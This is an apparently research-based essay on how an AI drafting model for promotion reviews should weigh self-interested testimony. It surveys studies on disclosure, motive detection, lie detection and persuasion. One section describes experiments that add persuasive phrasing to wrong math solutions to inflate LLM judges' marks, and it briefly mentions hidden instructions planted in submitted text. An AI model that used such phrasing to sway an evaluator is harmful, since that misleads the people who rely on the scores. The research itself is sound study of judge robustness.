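Real employees are not quite so calculating. In experiments by Chung and Harbaugh, most people showed at least a limited aversion to lying. But the result still explains why a drafting model should not make much of the difference between "excellent" and "outstanding" in a self-evaluation. When the author wants the highest rating available, words that anyone can use without penalty can at best distinguish broad groups of employees.

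There is more reason for optimism when people can't fake their evidence. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information when the parties can prove what they say. One interested party may be enough if the decision-maker is shrewd and knows both the relevant issues and what that party wants, because the decision-maker will assume that anything left out would hurt the party's case. If the decision-maker lacks that knowledge or shrewdness, competition generally isn't enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for a shrewd, well-informed decision-maker, since each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

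Dana and Omar's opposing interests probably help the panel get the migration's dates right. If Dana left out the delay, Omar would bring it up, and the panel could check. Their opposition isn't enough elsewhere in the file, because nobody can prove who held a team together and the panel doesn't know the project well enough to notice every gap. Omar normally can't see Dana's self-evaluation, so he can't answer it, and Dana can't answer his feedback. Their interests may also coincide on some points. If a manager on the panel had told both of them to skip a round of testing, neither would gain much by saying so.

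### When a disclosed stake makes advice worse

Telling the panel about each stake and letting its members make their own adjustments may not be enough. Drawing on an experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict of interest, and that disclosure can lead advisers to exaggerate more.

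Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. The researchers had 147 students act as advisers or estimators. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for an accurate guess. Advisers examined the jar closely and sent a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high. In half of the cases with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

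| Average, in dollars | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | 16.48 | 20.16 | 24.16 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimate | 3.61 | 5.17 | 7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | 5.25 | 5.14 | 6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between suggestion and estimate grew by only about $2.50, which could have been chance. Estimators made larger errors and earned less. Advisers may have raised their suggestions because they felt the estimators had been warned, which Cain and colleagues call moral licensing, or to make up for the discount they expected.

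People generally undervalued the jars, so an inflated suggestion could happen to be closer to the true value. A second study therefore used four Pittsburgh houses, which had sold for an average of about $190,000. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,500, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict about $255,000.

In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the house-price study, the main study in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosure. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on how much recipients discounted the advice or how accurate they were, though across the two studies combined, recipients ended up worse off financially. The evidence that disclosure encourages exaggeration is therefore stronger than the evidence about how it affects recipients.

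Other experiments have found benefits when recipients receive feedback, can punish bad advice, or deal with advisers who have strong professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made deliberate lying unrealistically obvious. Cain is defending his own earlier work, which calls for some discount, but the point about realism is easy to check against the experiments' designs. In some, advisers knew the narrow range that contained the true value and gave figures outside it, a clear sign of lying that a reader of performance reviews seldom gets.

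Reputation doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy let clients give advisers star ratings that later clients could see. An adviser earned 75 cents whenever a client chose them and a bonus of 50 cents if the client then picked a particular jar. The advisers showed no systematic bias without disclosure, but favoured the jar that earned them the bonus when there was disclosure. The experiment had only 72 people across both versions, but it resembles a workplace in that colleagues usually want to be trusted next time.

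How the reader learns about a stake also matters. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which advisers recommended the worse of two gambles because it paid them. Without disclosure, 52% of recipients followed the bad advice. When advisers had to disclose their interest themselves, 81% followed it, although they trusted it less. They felt that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation or a refusal to help. The effect was much weaker when recipients learned of the interest privately from an outside source.

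These were short encounters between strangers, and a promotion panel has more time and less reason to please Lena. Still, the findings support having human resources give the decision-maker a table, rather than requiring each author to attach a disclosure to their feedback. They also make it unwise to announce a standard discount in advance, because Lena would then have a reason to inflate her praise to offset it.

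### Whether judging the motive is a fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against the *ad hominem* fallacy of rejecting a claim because of who made it. Discounting Dana's claim because she wants a promotion can look like an example.

The warning is sound for arguments. If Dana writes that the log has her name on the task assignments, and that assigning tasks is a large part of leading a project, the panel can check the log and consider the reasoning. Her ambition has no bearing on either. But if she writes that she settled the team's disputes and offers no record or witness, the panel has only her word for it, so it has to consider how likely she would be to make the claim if it were false.

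Dana wants the panel to think she settled the disputes, but it would be a fallacy to conclude from this that she didn't. In the calculation, a stake can reduce her claim's effect to nothing but can't turn it into evidence against her. Discounting the claim also doesn't have to mean accusing her of anything. Cain and Banker stress that conflicts of interest often bias people who mean well, and the shared-reward experiment shows that a stake can even be a reason for more trust.

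A weaker version of the objection is right, because readers who learn of a motive may stop looking at the evidence. A drafting model that opens a paragraph with "Priya, who recently received a poor rating, alleges" encourages them to. The discount should apply only to the part of a claim that rests on the claimant's word. Once the panel has confirmed from the log that Priya submitted most of the late code changes, her resentment is no reason to doubt it.

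### The cost to honest people

Discounting treats honest and dishonest authors alike when the reader can't tell them apart. Suppose Dana would never claim to have led a project she didn't lead. Her statement should raise the panel's belief that she led the project to 0.9 or more, but the panel stops at 0.6 because other candidates in her position exaggerate. This is unjust to her, and choosing different numbers wouldn't fix it.

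Without the discount, every inflated claim would count in full. Honest candidates as a group would be worse off, because they compete with the exaggerators for the same posts.

The complaint that discounting rewards exaggeration is true of one kind of discount. If a panel reads "exceptional" as "good" and "good" as "average", everyone has a reason to choose a stronger word, and anyone who doesn't is at a disadvantage. The advisers in the coin experiment had the same incentive, because a higher suggestion still tended to pull the estimate up. In a follow-up that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, a smaller group toned down their advice after disclosure because they expected readers to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. But a review process shouldn't depend on such restraint.

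Exaggeration no longer helps an author when the AI gives no extra weight to stronger wording but much more weight to facts that someone can check. An honest author can then avoid the discount by supplying such a fact, which is harder for an exaggerator to do.

### Checkable detail and corroboration

Instead of "I led the migration", Dana could make a narrower claim, such as "I assigned the team's tasks in the project log on the first day". If that is true, the probability that she would say it might be 0.6, since many people who did assign the tasks wouldn't bother to mention it. If it is false, the probability might be 0.05, since she would be taking a foolish risk when anyone on the panel can open the log. The ratio is 12, which raises belief in the narrower claim from 0.5 to 0.92 before anybody has checked. Her stake hasn't changed, but the chance of being caught makes her less likely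 to say it falsely.

Specific detail supports a claim only if someone could check it and the author knows that. "I spent the night of the fourteenth calming everyone down" is vivid and specific, but it adds little if no message or witness could contradict it. An AI tool may also add this kind of detail when an employee asks it to make a self-evaluation "more specific."

Checking the claim is better still, and it makes the exact size of the discount less important. Two panel members might disagree about whether Dana would falsely claim leadership with probability 0.4 or 0.8. After hearing her claim, the first would put the probability that she led the project at 0.69 and the second at 0.53, and arguing about her character might not settle the difference. Suppose instead that they open the log and find entries showing Dana assigning the tasks. If such entries would appear with probability 0.9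 if she led the project and 0.2 if she didn't, they alone raise the probability that she led it from 0.5 to 0.82, whatever the panel members think of her motives.

Corroboration, meaning support from a source that doesn't depend on the person making the claim, helps for the same reason. Robertson (2011), writing in the *Emory Law Journal*, concluded that the presence of an unbiased adviser was the strongest determinant of how well laypeople performed. Consistent with this, Loewenstein and colleagues report that people took conflicted advice on its own almost at face value, with or without disclosure, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict. Even then, conditions had to be nearly perfect, in that readers had to know which adviser was biased, the biased advice had to be clearly wrong, and both pieces had to arrive together. A panel that receives Lena's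 praise on Monday and a neutral colleague's account on Friday may not get the full benefit.

The draft should leave out the probabilities. A sentence such as "there is a 60% chance that Dana led the migration" would make a manager's guess look like a measurement. It is more useful for the drafting model to list what would confirm each important claim that rests on an interested party's word. The log would confirm task assignments and dates, and the planning document's edit history, if one exists, could confirm claims about the plan's design. To confirm claims about the disputes, the manager would have to ask the people who were in them.

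## Whether language models notice motives and allow for them

A panel can work out likelihood ratios for two or three important claims, but it won't do so for every sentence in Dana's file. Most of the weighing happens when the drafting model writes either "Dana led the migration" or "Dana says she led the migration". Experiments suggest that models can allow for a source's stake when someone spells it out, but do so less reliably when the text is long or only hints at the stake.

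### Advice compared with an answer seen by accident

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct tests, in three experiments on motivational vigilance. The first tested whether a model treats information differently when it is meant to influence the model.

Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the two colours. The first player has 20 easy pictures, and the second has 20 hard ones with the same answers. The second player makes a guess, sees a number from the first player, and may then revise the guess. The number is either advice the first player chose to send or the first player's real answer, which the second player has "spied". In some rounds the players share a reward, and in others only the better player gets one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both roles. The pictures they saw had added visual noise to make them unsure of their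 first guesses.

Both models moved further towards an answer they had spied on than towards one given as advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed, and this difference was larger than in people. Asking the models to reason step by step first made them easier to influence, and they usually moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, compared with about 35% for people.

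Dana's file contains the same contrast, between the log's automatic entries and her self-evaluation. Unlike the game, though, a file often doesn't identify which kind of information the model is reading, so whoever assembles it should add a label to any notes Dana typed into the log, marking them as her testimony.

### Recommendations from people with something to gain

The second experiment gives language models the test that Oktar and colleagues gave to people, with the same 16 combinations of recommender and bonus. Each model rates how good the recommended card, house or treatment seems each time. In separate conversations, it rates how much it trusts each recommender and how attractive each bonus would be to the recommender.

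Wu and colleagues then put the model's own trust and incentive ratings into Oktar's formula to predict how far each recommendation should move someone who holds those views. The first column of figures below is the correlation between those predictions and the model's actual answers, and the second compares the model's answers with people's.

| Model | Type | Consistency with its own ratings | Agreement with people |
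|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Large | 0.911 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Large | 0.876 | 0.922 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large | 0.845 | 0.941 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Large | 0.788 | 0.925 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.716 | 0.712 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.705 | 0.861 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small | 0.608 | 0.701 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Small | 0.349 | 0.550 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.326 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Small | 0.288 | 0.266 |

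The large models did well, unlike most of the small ones. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were less consistent than the large ordinary models.

DeepSeek-R1's low average combines a correlation of 0.793 when it received the advice itself with one of −0.141 when it was helping a user who had received it. The two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also did slightly worse in the helper's role, while the large non-reasoning models were about equally consistent in both. A drafting model is always in the helper's role, because it reads testimony that people wrote for a manager or panel. Its response to advice addressed to itself may therefore poorly predict how it drafts.

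### What the correlation leaves out

The first column measures whether a model's conclusions fit its own stated views about the speaker. A model that trusted Omar completely and Lena not at all could score a perfect 1 if its conclusions followed from those views. None of these correlations measures accuracy, because the credit cards and houses were invented and nobody can say how good they were.

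A correlation also doesn't measure whether the discount is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the formula implies ratings of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 for four recommendations, and a model gives 60, 70, 80 and 90 instead. The correlation is exactly 1, because the model's ratings rise by 10 points whenever the formula's rise by 20. But they should rise twice as much, and the least trustworthy recommendation gets three times the rating it should.

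Agreement with people has the same limitation, and people are an imperfect standard. In the coin-jar experiment, people who knew an adviser had a conflict of interest still discounted the advice too little.

### Sponsored videos

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the invented advice with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos. The model received a transcript without brand names, the video's title and some information about the channel. The researchers asked it separately how good the product was, how much the channel gained from the deal and how far viewers could trust the channel. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each in four versions that varied whether the model reasoned first and whether it answered for itself or for a user.

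Consistency almost disappeared, with the 12 correlations ranging from −0.01 to 0.19 and averaging about 0.06. The researchers then added a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives in recommending the product. All 12 correlations rose, eight of them by a statistically significant amount, but the average was still only about 0.18. The highest was 0.312, which means the formula explains only about a tenth of the variation in that model's product ratings.

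Length seems to be part of the problem. With the reminder in place, the researchers compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest quarter. Correlations were higher for the short transcripts in 10 of the 12 versions and effectively zero for both groups in the other two. In one version of GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.386 for short transcripts and zero for long ones. Each figure comes from only about 75 adverts, and long adverts may differ from short ones in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

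The low correlations don't prove that the models believed the adverts. Oktar's formula includes only motives and incentives, but a transcript can also contain useful facts about the product, so a model that sensibly based its rating on those facts would score badly. The reminder's effect suggests that the models neglected motives to some extent, but this may not explain the whole drop.

This experiment is the closest of the three to a file of workplace feedback, which is also long and full of other information. The file is harder in one respect, because a sponsored segment usually makes clear that someone is selling something, while Omar's feedback contains nothing about his application.

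### Newer models and stakes that a text only hints at

All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, and no one appears to have published a rerun on current ones. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to language teaching but again used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The results may therefore understate how well a 2026 model can allow for an explicitly stated incentive, though recent studies with other designs still find problems.

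In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on a task that resembles office work. Each model read workplace chat threads in which sources gave conflicting estimates of a number, such as the share of customers a start-up keeps, and then gave its own estimate. In some threads, a short remark hinted at a source's stake. For example, an analyst might mention having brought in the deal, or a colleague might add that the customer praising the start-up had also invested in it.

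These remarks made little difference. Pradhan and Goley scored each estimate on a scale where 0 matched the other sources' average and 1 matched the analyst's figure. The remarks changed the score by 0.018 on average, and by 0.056 when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. In a thread where the analyst says 75% and the others average 46%, a change of 0.056 moves the estimate by 1.6 percentage points.

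This doesn't establish that the models ignore stakes. Some of the remarks, such as an epidemiologist's comment about having presented the same method at a conference, hardly describe a conflict of interest. The published average also combines remarks about the analyst with remarks about the other sources, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. But a real file is likely to contain hints of this kind. Omar might write that he has "been thinking about how this team should run", and a reader who didn't know about his application would probably not realize that he has a stake.

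A model can also recognise a relevant fact about a source without using it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), 13 models read conflicting reports from two sources, one of which had been right more often. The researchers then swapped the two track records and checked whether each model switched to the other source.

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap, in percentage points |
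|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

A past record of accuracy is different from a motive, and other features of the reports could reasonably influence the choice too. But *Under the Influence* (2026) found a similar gap for motives in six leading models, which could judge an adviser's intentions accurately but still trusted the adviser too readily. So a manager who asks a drafting model whether Omar has a conflict of interest, and gets the right answer, can't assume that the draft allows for it.

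Giving a model an explicit rule for weighing evidence may help. When Zhang and colleagues added one to a structured summary of the facts, two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) responded more strongly to the sources' records, by 39 and 47 percentage points. A smaller Qwen model showed no comparable improvement.

How testimony reaches the model may also matter. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed false claims far more often when the claims seemed to come from a credible outside source than when they came from the user. Claims presented as the official result of a lookup tool were particularly influential. A company system that fetches Omar's feedback from an internal database could therefore make his opinion look like an official record.

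For Dana's file, these findings support putting each author's stake directly beside their testimony, with a rule for how to use it. For example, the rule could require the draft to attribute any uncorroborated claim by an interested party to that person. Having the model assess each document separately before drafting may also help, since the models were more consistent on short adverts. Both suggestions extrapolate from adverts and invented reports, and the results could differ for performance reviews.

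### Models see kinder motives than people do

When nobody tells a model about an author's stake, it may still make assumptions about why the author wrote. Two studies from 2026 suggest that these assumptions are kinder than people's, at least about someone who reports wrongdoing. (Their first author is Xiaoyan Wu, a different researcher from the Wu who led the vigilance experiments.)

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor, Bauer, who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. Bauer either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a newspaper. The researchers compared published answers from two groups of 125 and 742 people with answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b. Each model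 answered as 200 simulated members of the public for each version of the story.

On average, the models rated Bauer's desire to help others 1.13 points higher than people did on a six-point scale, and hostility 1.07 points lower. They also rated duty higher and self-interest lower. In the smaller group, people rated Bauer as no more motivated to help others when reporting the fraud than when keeping quiet, and as somewhat more hostile. Every model rated the desire to help higher when Bauer reported the fraud, but the models differed on whether hostility was higher too.

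The models nevertheless ranked Bauer's moral character across the four versions much as people did. Someone who compared only the final judgments would have missed the difference in motives.

Attributing kinder motives to Bauer isn't necessarily a mistake, because Bauer is fictional and has no true motive, and people may be too suspicious of whistleblowers. The researchers also used only one story and didn't preregister their analysis, or publicly commit to it in advance. Priya's position is different from Bauer's too, because she is complaining about harm to herself. The study is a reason to check whether a model gives complainants too much credit, but it can't show that a model would be too kind to Priya.

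### How much of the kindness appears only in the answer

A model that rarely mentions hostility might have detected it and left it out, or might not have detected it. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by examining the internals of Gemma 4 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the activations to detect one property of the text. Wu and Shi trained a probe for each of four motives, using descriptions of 70 everyday events. Each event had four versions that differed only in the stated reason for the person's action. They then applied the probes to Gemma's activations just before it rated Bauer's motive, and compared the results with the rating.

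They put both readings on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. The results below are for 200 simulated respondents who read that Bauer had reported the fraud to the clinic's compliance office.

| Motive | Probe reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
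| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings for self-interest and intent to harm differed from the probe readings by no more than chance could explain. The probes found little suspicion, so the ratings did not seem to leave any out. The ratings for duty and concern for others were well above the probe readings, so the model seems to add some of the virtue when it answers.

This weakens the case for simply instructing a model to be more suspicious. Wu and Shi warn that a remedy could make a model talk more about malice without changing how it represents the person. A drafting model might then insinuate more without judging the evidence any better.

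This comparison is stronger than the earlier study because the researchers preregistered it and repeated their pilot with new simulated respondents. But a probe detects only one kind of pattern, so a low reading doesn't prove that information about a motive is absent. The internal results also come from one fairly small model. Four newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, likewise rated Bauer as more helpful and less hostile than people did, but the researchers couldn't examine their activations.

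A further test used a parallel story about an insurance employee, Stephan, and had Gemma explain his behaviour in its own words. Across the four versions of the story, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added one sentence giving Stephan a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With a control sentence about moving an armchair instead, it was 7% or less.

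If the stakes table leaves out Priya's poor rating, a drafting model may assume that she is acting from duty. If the table says she resents Dana, the model may present the complaint as revenge. The experiment can't show whether Gemma overreacted to the grudge, because people never read that version. But it does show how much one sentence can change a model's account of somebody's motives, which is another reason for the table to record Priya's conflict of interest and leave out the guess about resentment.

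### Why the draft should not call anyone a liar

A company might hope that a model could recognise lies from their wording and so avoid questions of motive. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) notes that the average person relying on intuition detects lies barely better than chance. It also cites a meta-analysis in which 3,653 machine-learning models trained to detect lies had an average accuracy of 74.4%.

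That accuracy would still be too low for a personnel file. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 74% of lies and 74% of honest statements, and 100 of 1,000 statements are lies (the numbers are illustrative). It would flag 74 of the lies and 234 of the 900 honest statements, so 76% of the 308 flagged statements would be honest.

Accuracy may fall below even 74% when a detector is used on an unfamiliar kind of text. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger asked people to argue in writing for various statements and to report what they actually believed. The researchers counted a text as deceptive if its writer didn't believe the argument, whether or not the argument was correct. None of the usual verbal signs of lying, such as fewer details or fewer uses of "I", had a statistically significant relationship with deception in these texts. Detection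 methods that had worked on some other collections did about as well as chance on this one.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that earlier detectors had probably learned the quirks of particular collections of text. Pfründer and colleagues are more optimistic, citing successes with fake reviews, court transcripts and other material. Under either view, an employer is poorly placed to detect lies this way, because it has no large collection of self-evaluations already sorted into honest and dishonest ones. Participants in the belief study had little to lose, so a lie told to win a promotion might leave clearer traces than theirs did, but that possibility doesn't justify accusing Dana.

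Like people, general-purpose language models also tend to judge statements honest whether or not they are, a tendency called truth bias. When Velutharambath and colleagues simply asked four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether an author was being deceptive, the models labelled most of the belief-based texts truthful. Asking models to reason step by step made smaller ones more likely to call texts deceptive, while larger ones, including GPT-4o, mostly kept their truth bias. Changing the prompt could therefore change who looked dishonest, but it did not make detection much more accurate on the belief-based texts.

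The reasons Mistral 7B gave for its mistakes show what it relied on. It often cited factual accuracy, a sincere tone or the expression of personal beliefs. When one participant argued, without believing it, that camels store water in their humps, Mistral found no deception and praised the author for correcting a misconception. These tests predate the current generation of models, which would probably identify the claim as false. But the facts don't reveal what an author believed, and in a performance review the model usually doesn't have them.

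AI editing makes style even less informative. When Pfründer and colleagues had a language model rewrite false personal stories, a trained detector usually classified the new versions as truthful. The same model was much worse at making true stories look false. If a chatbot has polished Dana's self-evaluation, the fluent and sincere tone may reflect only the chatbot's editing.

A drafting model should not call anyone a liar, or use milder terms such as "embellished" or "not credible", because it can't tell from the text what the author believed. For the same reason, it shouldn't tell the panel that a statement "appears sincere".

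The draft can still report a conflict between a statement and the evidence. In Dana's case, it could say that she describes herself as having led the migration, that the log shows her assigning its tasks, and that Priya submitted most of the code changes in the final weeks. It could also suggest that the panel ask Dana what she did during those weeks.

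## How persuasive writing in the source material sways a model

A draft can favour Dana because she writes well, even if it never calls anyone a liar. Her self-evaluation could sway the draft through rhetoric that adds no evidence, through polish and length, or through a one-sided choice of true facts. The table shows how each would change one plain sentence.

| Version | Sentence | What it adds |
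|---|---|---|
| Plain | "I opened the project and gave people their tasks." | Two facts that the panel can check in the log |
| Rhetoric | "I opened the project and gave people their tasks, which is the kind of initiative this panel has always rewarded." | Nothing |
| Polish | "I launched the billing migration and allocated its tasks across the team." | Nothing, since the facts are the same |
| One-sided facts | "I opened the project, gave people their tasks and saw the new system go live." | A true fact, with no mention of who wrote the code |

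The rhetoric shouldn't change the panel's view at all, and neither should the polish, unless the new job involves a lot of writing. The one-sided sentence is true and the panel should believe it, but a reader may wrongly conclude from it that Dana did most of the work. A model can make that mistake even if it isn't influenced by style.

All three tend to help interested parties, because someone who wants a promotion has more reason to work hard on wording than a colleague with nothing to gain. A model that responds to wording will therefore often give extra weight to the testimony it should discount most.

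### Persuasive phrases added to wrong answers

Math problems let researchers test the effect of rhetoric alone, because persuasive wording can't make a wrong answer correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six standard test sets and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. Human reviewers checked that they could follow the reasoning in each solution. Fourteen LLM judges (language models that score or rank text) then marked the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive phrasing.

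The researchers tried seven techniques. The figures below cover four of the judges on all six test sets, which makes 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | Added phrasing | Cases in which the mark rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | A reminder of the writer's effort and a hope that the mark will reflect it | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | A claim that the judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
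| Identity | A suggestion that a model built for logic will naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | A claim that an expert has checked the answer | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | Praise for the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | A claim that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | A mention of difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

These averages exclude cases where the mark fell or stayed the same, so they overstate the typical effect. Hwang and colleagues put the largest rise at 8%, which matches GPT-3.5 Turbo's result on one set of competition problems, where the consistency technique raised the average mark it gave from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques could raise marks further. With Qwen 2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, consistency and identity together raised marks by 6% to 11%, depending on the test set.

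Some appeals backfired. When a solution came with a claim that most people agreed with it, GPT-4o marked it 2.6% to 6.5% lower across all six test sets. These drops also make it unlikely that the extra words alone caused the rises elsewhere.

Hwang and colleagues instructed Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore any attempt to win a higher score and to mark the solution on its quality. This weakened the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did not work against appeals to identity and reciprocity. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase the bias, because the model often repeated the persuasive language in its reasons for the mark. The researchers tried these instructions on one model and one test set, so other models might respond better.

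Mathematics problems make the effect of persuasive writing easy to isolate, but grading them is quite different from assessing a person. A judge can check a sum for itself, so an expert's approval adds nothing. In Dana's file, "the head of finance checked the new invoices" would be useful evidence if the head of finance confirmed it. Difficult circumstances can't make a wrong answer right, but they might explain why a migration ran late. A drafting model that ignored every sentence of these kinds would lose useful information. It also writes prose instead of giving a mark, and there is no answer key to check its account of Dana's year against.

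Submitted text can also contain hidden instructions to the model, which are an attack on the system and need technical safeguards.

### Newer models and better advocates

The judges in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier, but later models still respond to the way someone presents a case. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. So Dana could sway a model without trying to manipulate it, just by sincerely explaining how good planning saved the project, even if the planning made little difference.

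In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models choose between two sides when experts disagree about the right answer, a task closer to a promotion panel's. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had split. Four models of differing skill, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, wrote arguments for both sides. Models in 20 different set-ups then read the facts with one argument for each side and decided who should win.

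The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The stronger advocates won more than half the time in every set-up, with averages between 58% and 70%. In the most uneven pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges, the range was 66% to 79%.

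These figures don't prove that rhetoric swayed the models, because a good judge should follow a better argument. To separate content from form, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. The gap between stronger and weaker advocates changed little, though it should have narrowed if content explained most of it. They also ran eight contests in which a model with the summary argued against the same model without it. The version with the summary won more often in all eight, taking 51% to 68% of the decisions. Content therefore mattered, but form may still explain much of the difference between advocates.

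Two law graduates also compared pairs of the arguments. Like the models, both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive advocate. The models consistently ranked GPT-4o last, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an unreliable standard. Still, the models seem to respond partly to features that these readers did not value.

Swapping the order of the arguments also changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials with the large commercial models, and in 58% with one small model. If Dana's self-evaluation always comes first in the file, its position, as well as its wording, could influence the draft.

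### Arguments that change people's minds

People also respond to rhetoric, so a manager might at least hope that the same arguments convince models and people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users state an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers assembled 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models, including GPT-5.5, read the replies one at a time and judged whether each had succeeded.

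The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored between 0.079 and 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

Longer replies did better with both people and models. But the models gave more weight than people did to appeals to credibility, such as the writer's experience or expertise, and less to appeals to emotion. Replies that relied on emotion alone succeeded with 42% of people, while the models accepted 24% of such replies on average. These figures are rough because only about 1% of replies were of this kind. If the pattern holds for workplace documents, a model could give too much weight to Dana's mention of her years of experience and too little to Priya's account of how it felt to go uncredited.

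In this version of the test, each model played the person who wrote the original post. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge as outside observers instead, all eight became harder to persuade. They accepted fewer replies that had failed with people, but they also rejected more that had succeeded. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrongly accepted replies fell from 37.6% of all judgments to 8.6%, but wrongly rejected ones rose from 8.0% to 38.2%, so its total error rate barely changed.

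Telling a drafting model to read the file as a neutral observer might therefore make it more sceptical without making it better at recognising good testimony. The comparison is loose, though, because an argument can change someone's mind and still be wrong. The observers also had to predict another person's reaction, whereas a drafting model has to weigh evidence.

### Confident and hesitant answers

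Tests on job applicants come closer to Dana's case. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, collected 100 interview questions and paired each with two answers that had the same content, one confident and one with hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". Seven models marked the answers on a five-point scale and then decided whether the candidate should advance.

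Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6%, apparently because it uses the lower score as the base.) The models also rejected the hedging candidates more often, or advanced them only with reservations.

The effect persists in current models. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had them review scientific papers rewritten to sound more or less confident without changing the science. Confidence had a strong and consistent effect on the evaluations. The models also raised substantially different arguments about different versions of the same paper. A drafting model could likewise describe Dana's strengths and weaknesses differently, even if its overall judgment stayed the same.

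Emphatic words such as "certainly" had no clear effect on the models in the Reddit study, which seems to conflict with the other findings. But those models were predicting a reaction, while the interview and paper models were judging quality, and adding "certainly" is different from leaving out "I think".

If Dana writes "I think the plan was mine" in a performance review, she may be unsure, and the panel should know that. Kharchenko and colleagues chose hedges that would not suggest a lack of knowledge, so the lower marks in their experiment were a mistake. In a real file, a model often can't tell whether a hedge expresses doubt or is just the way someone writes. Keeping the employee's own qualification in the draft is safer than deleting it or treating it as a weakness.

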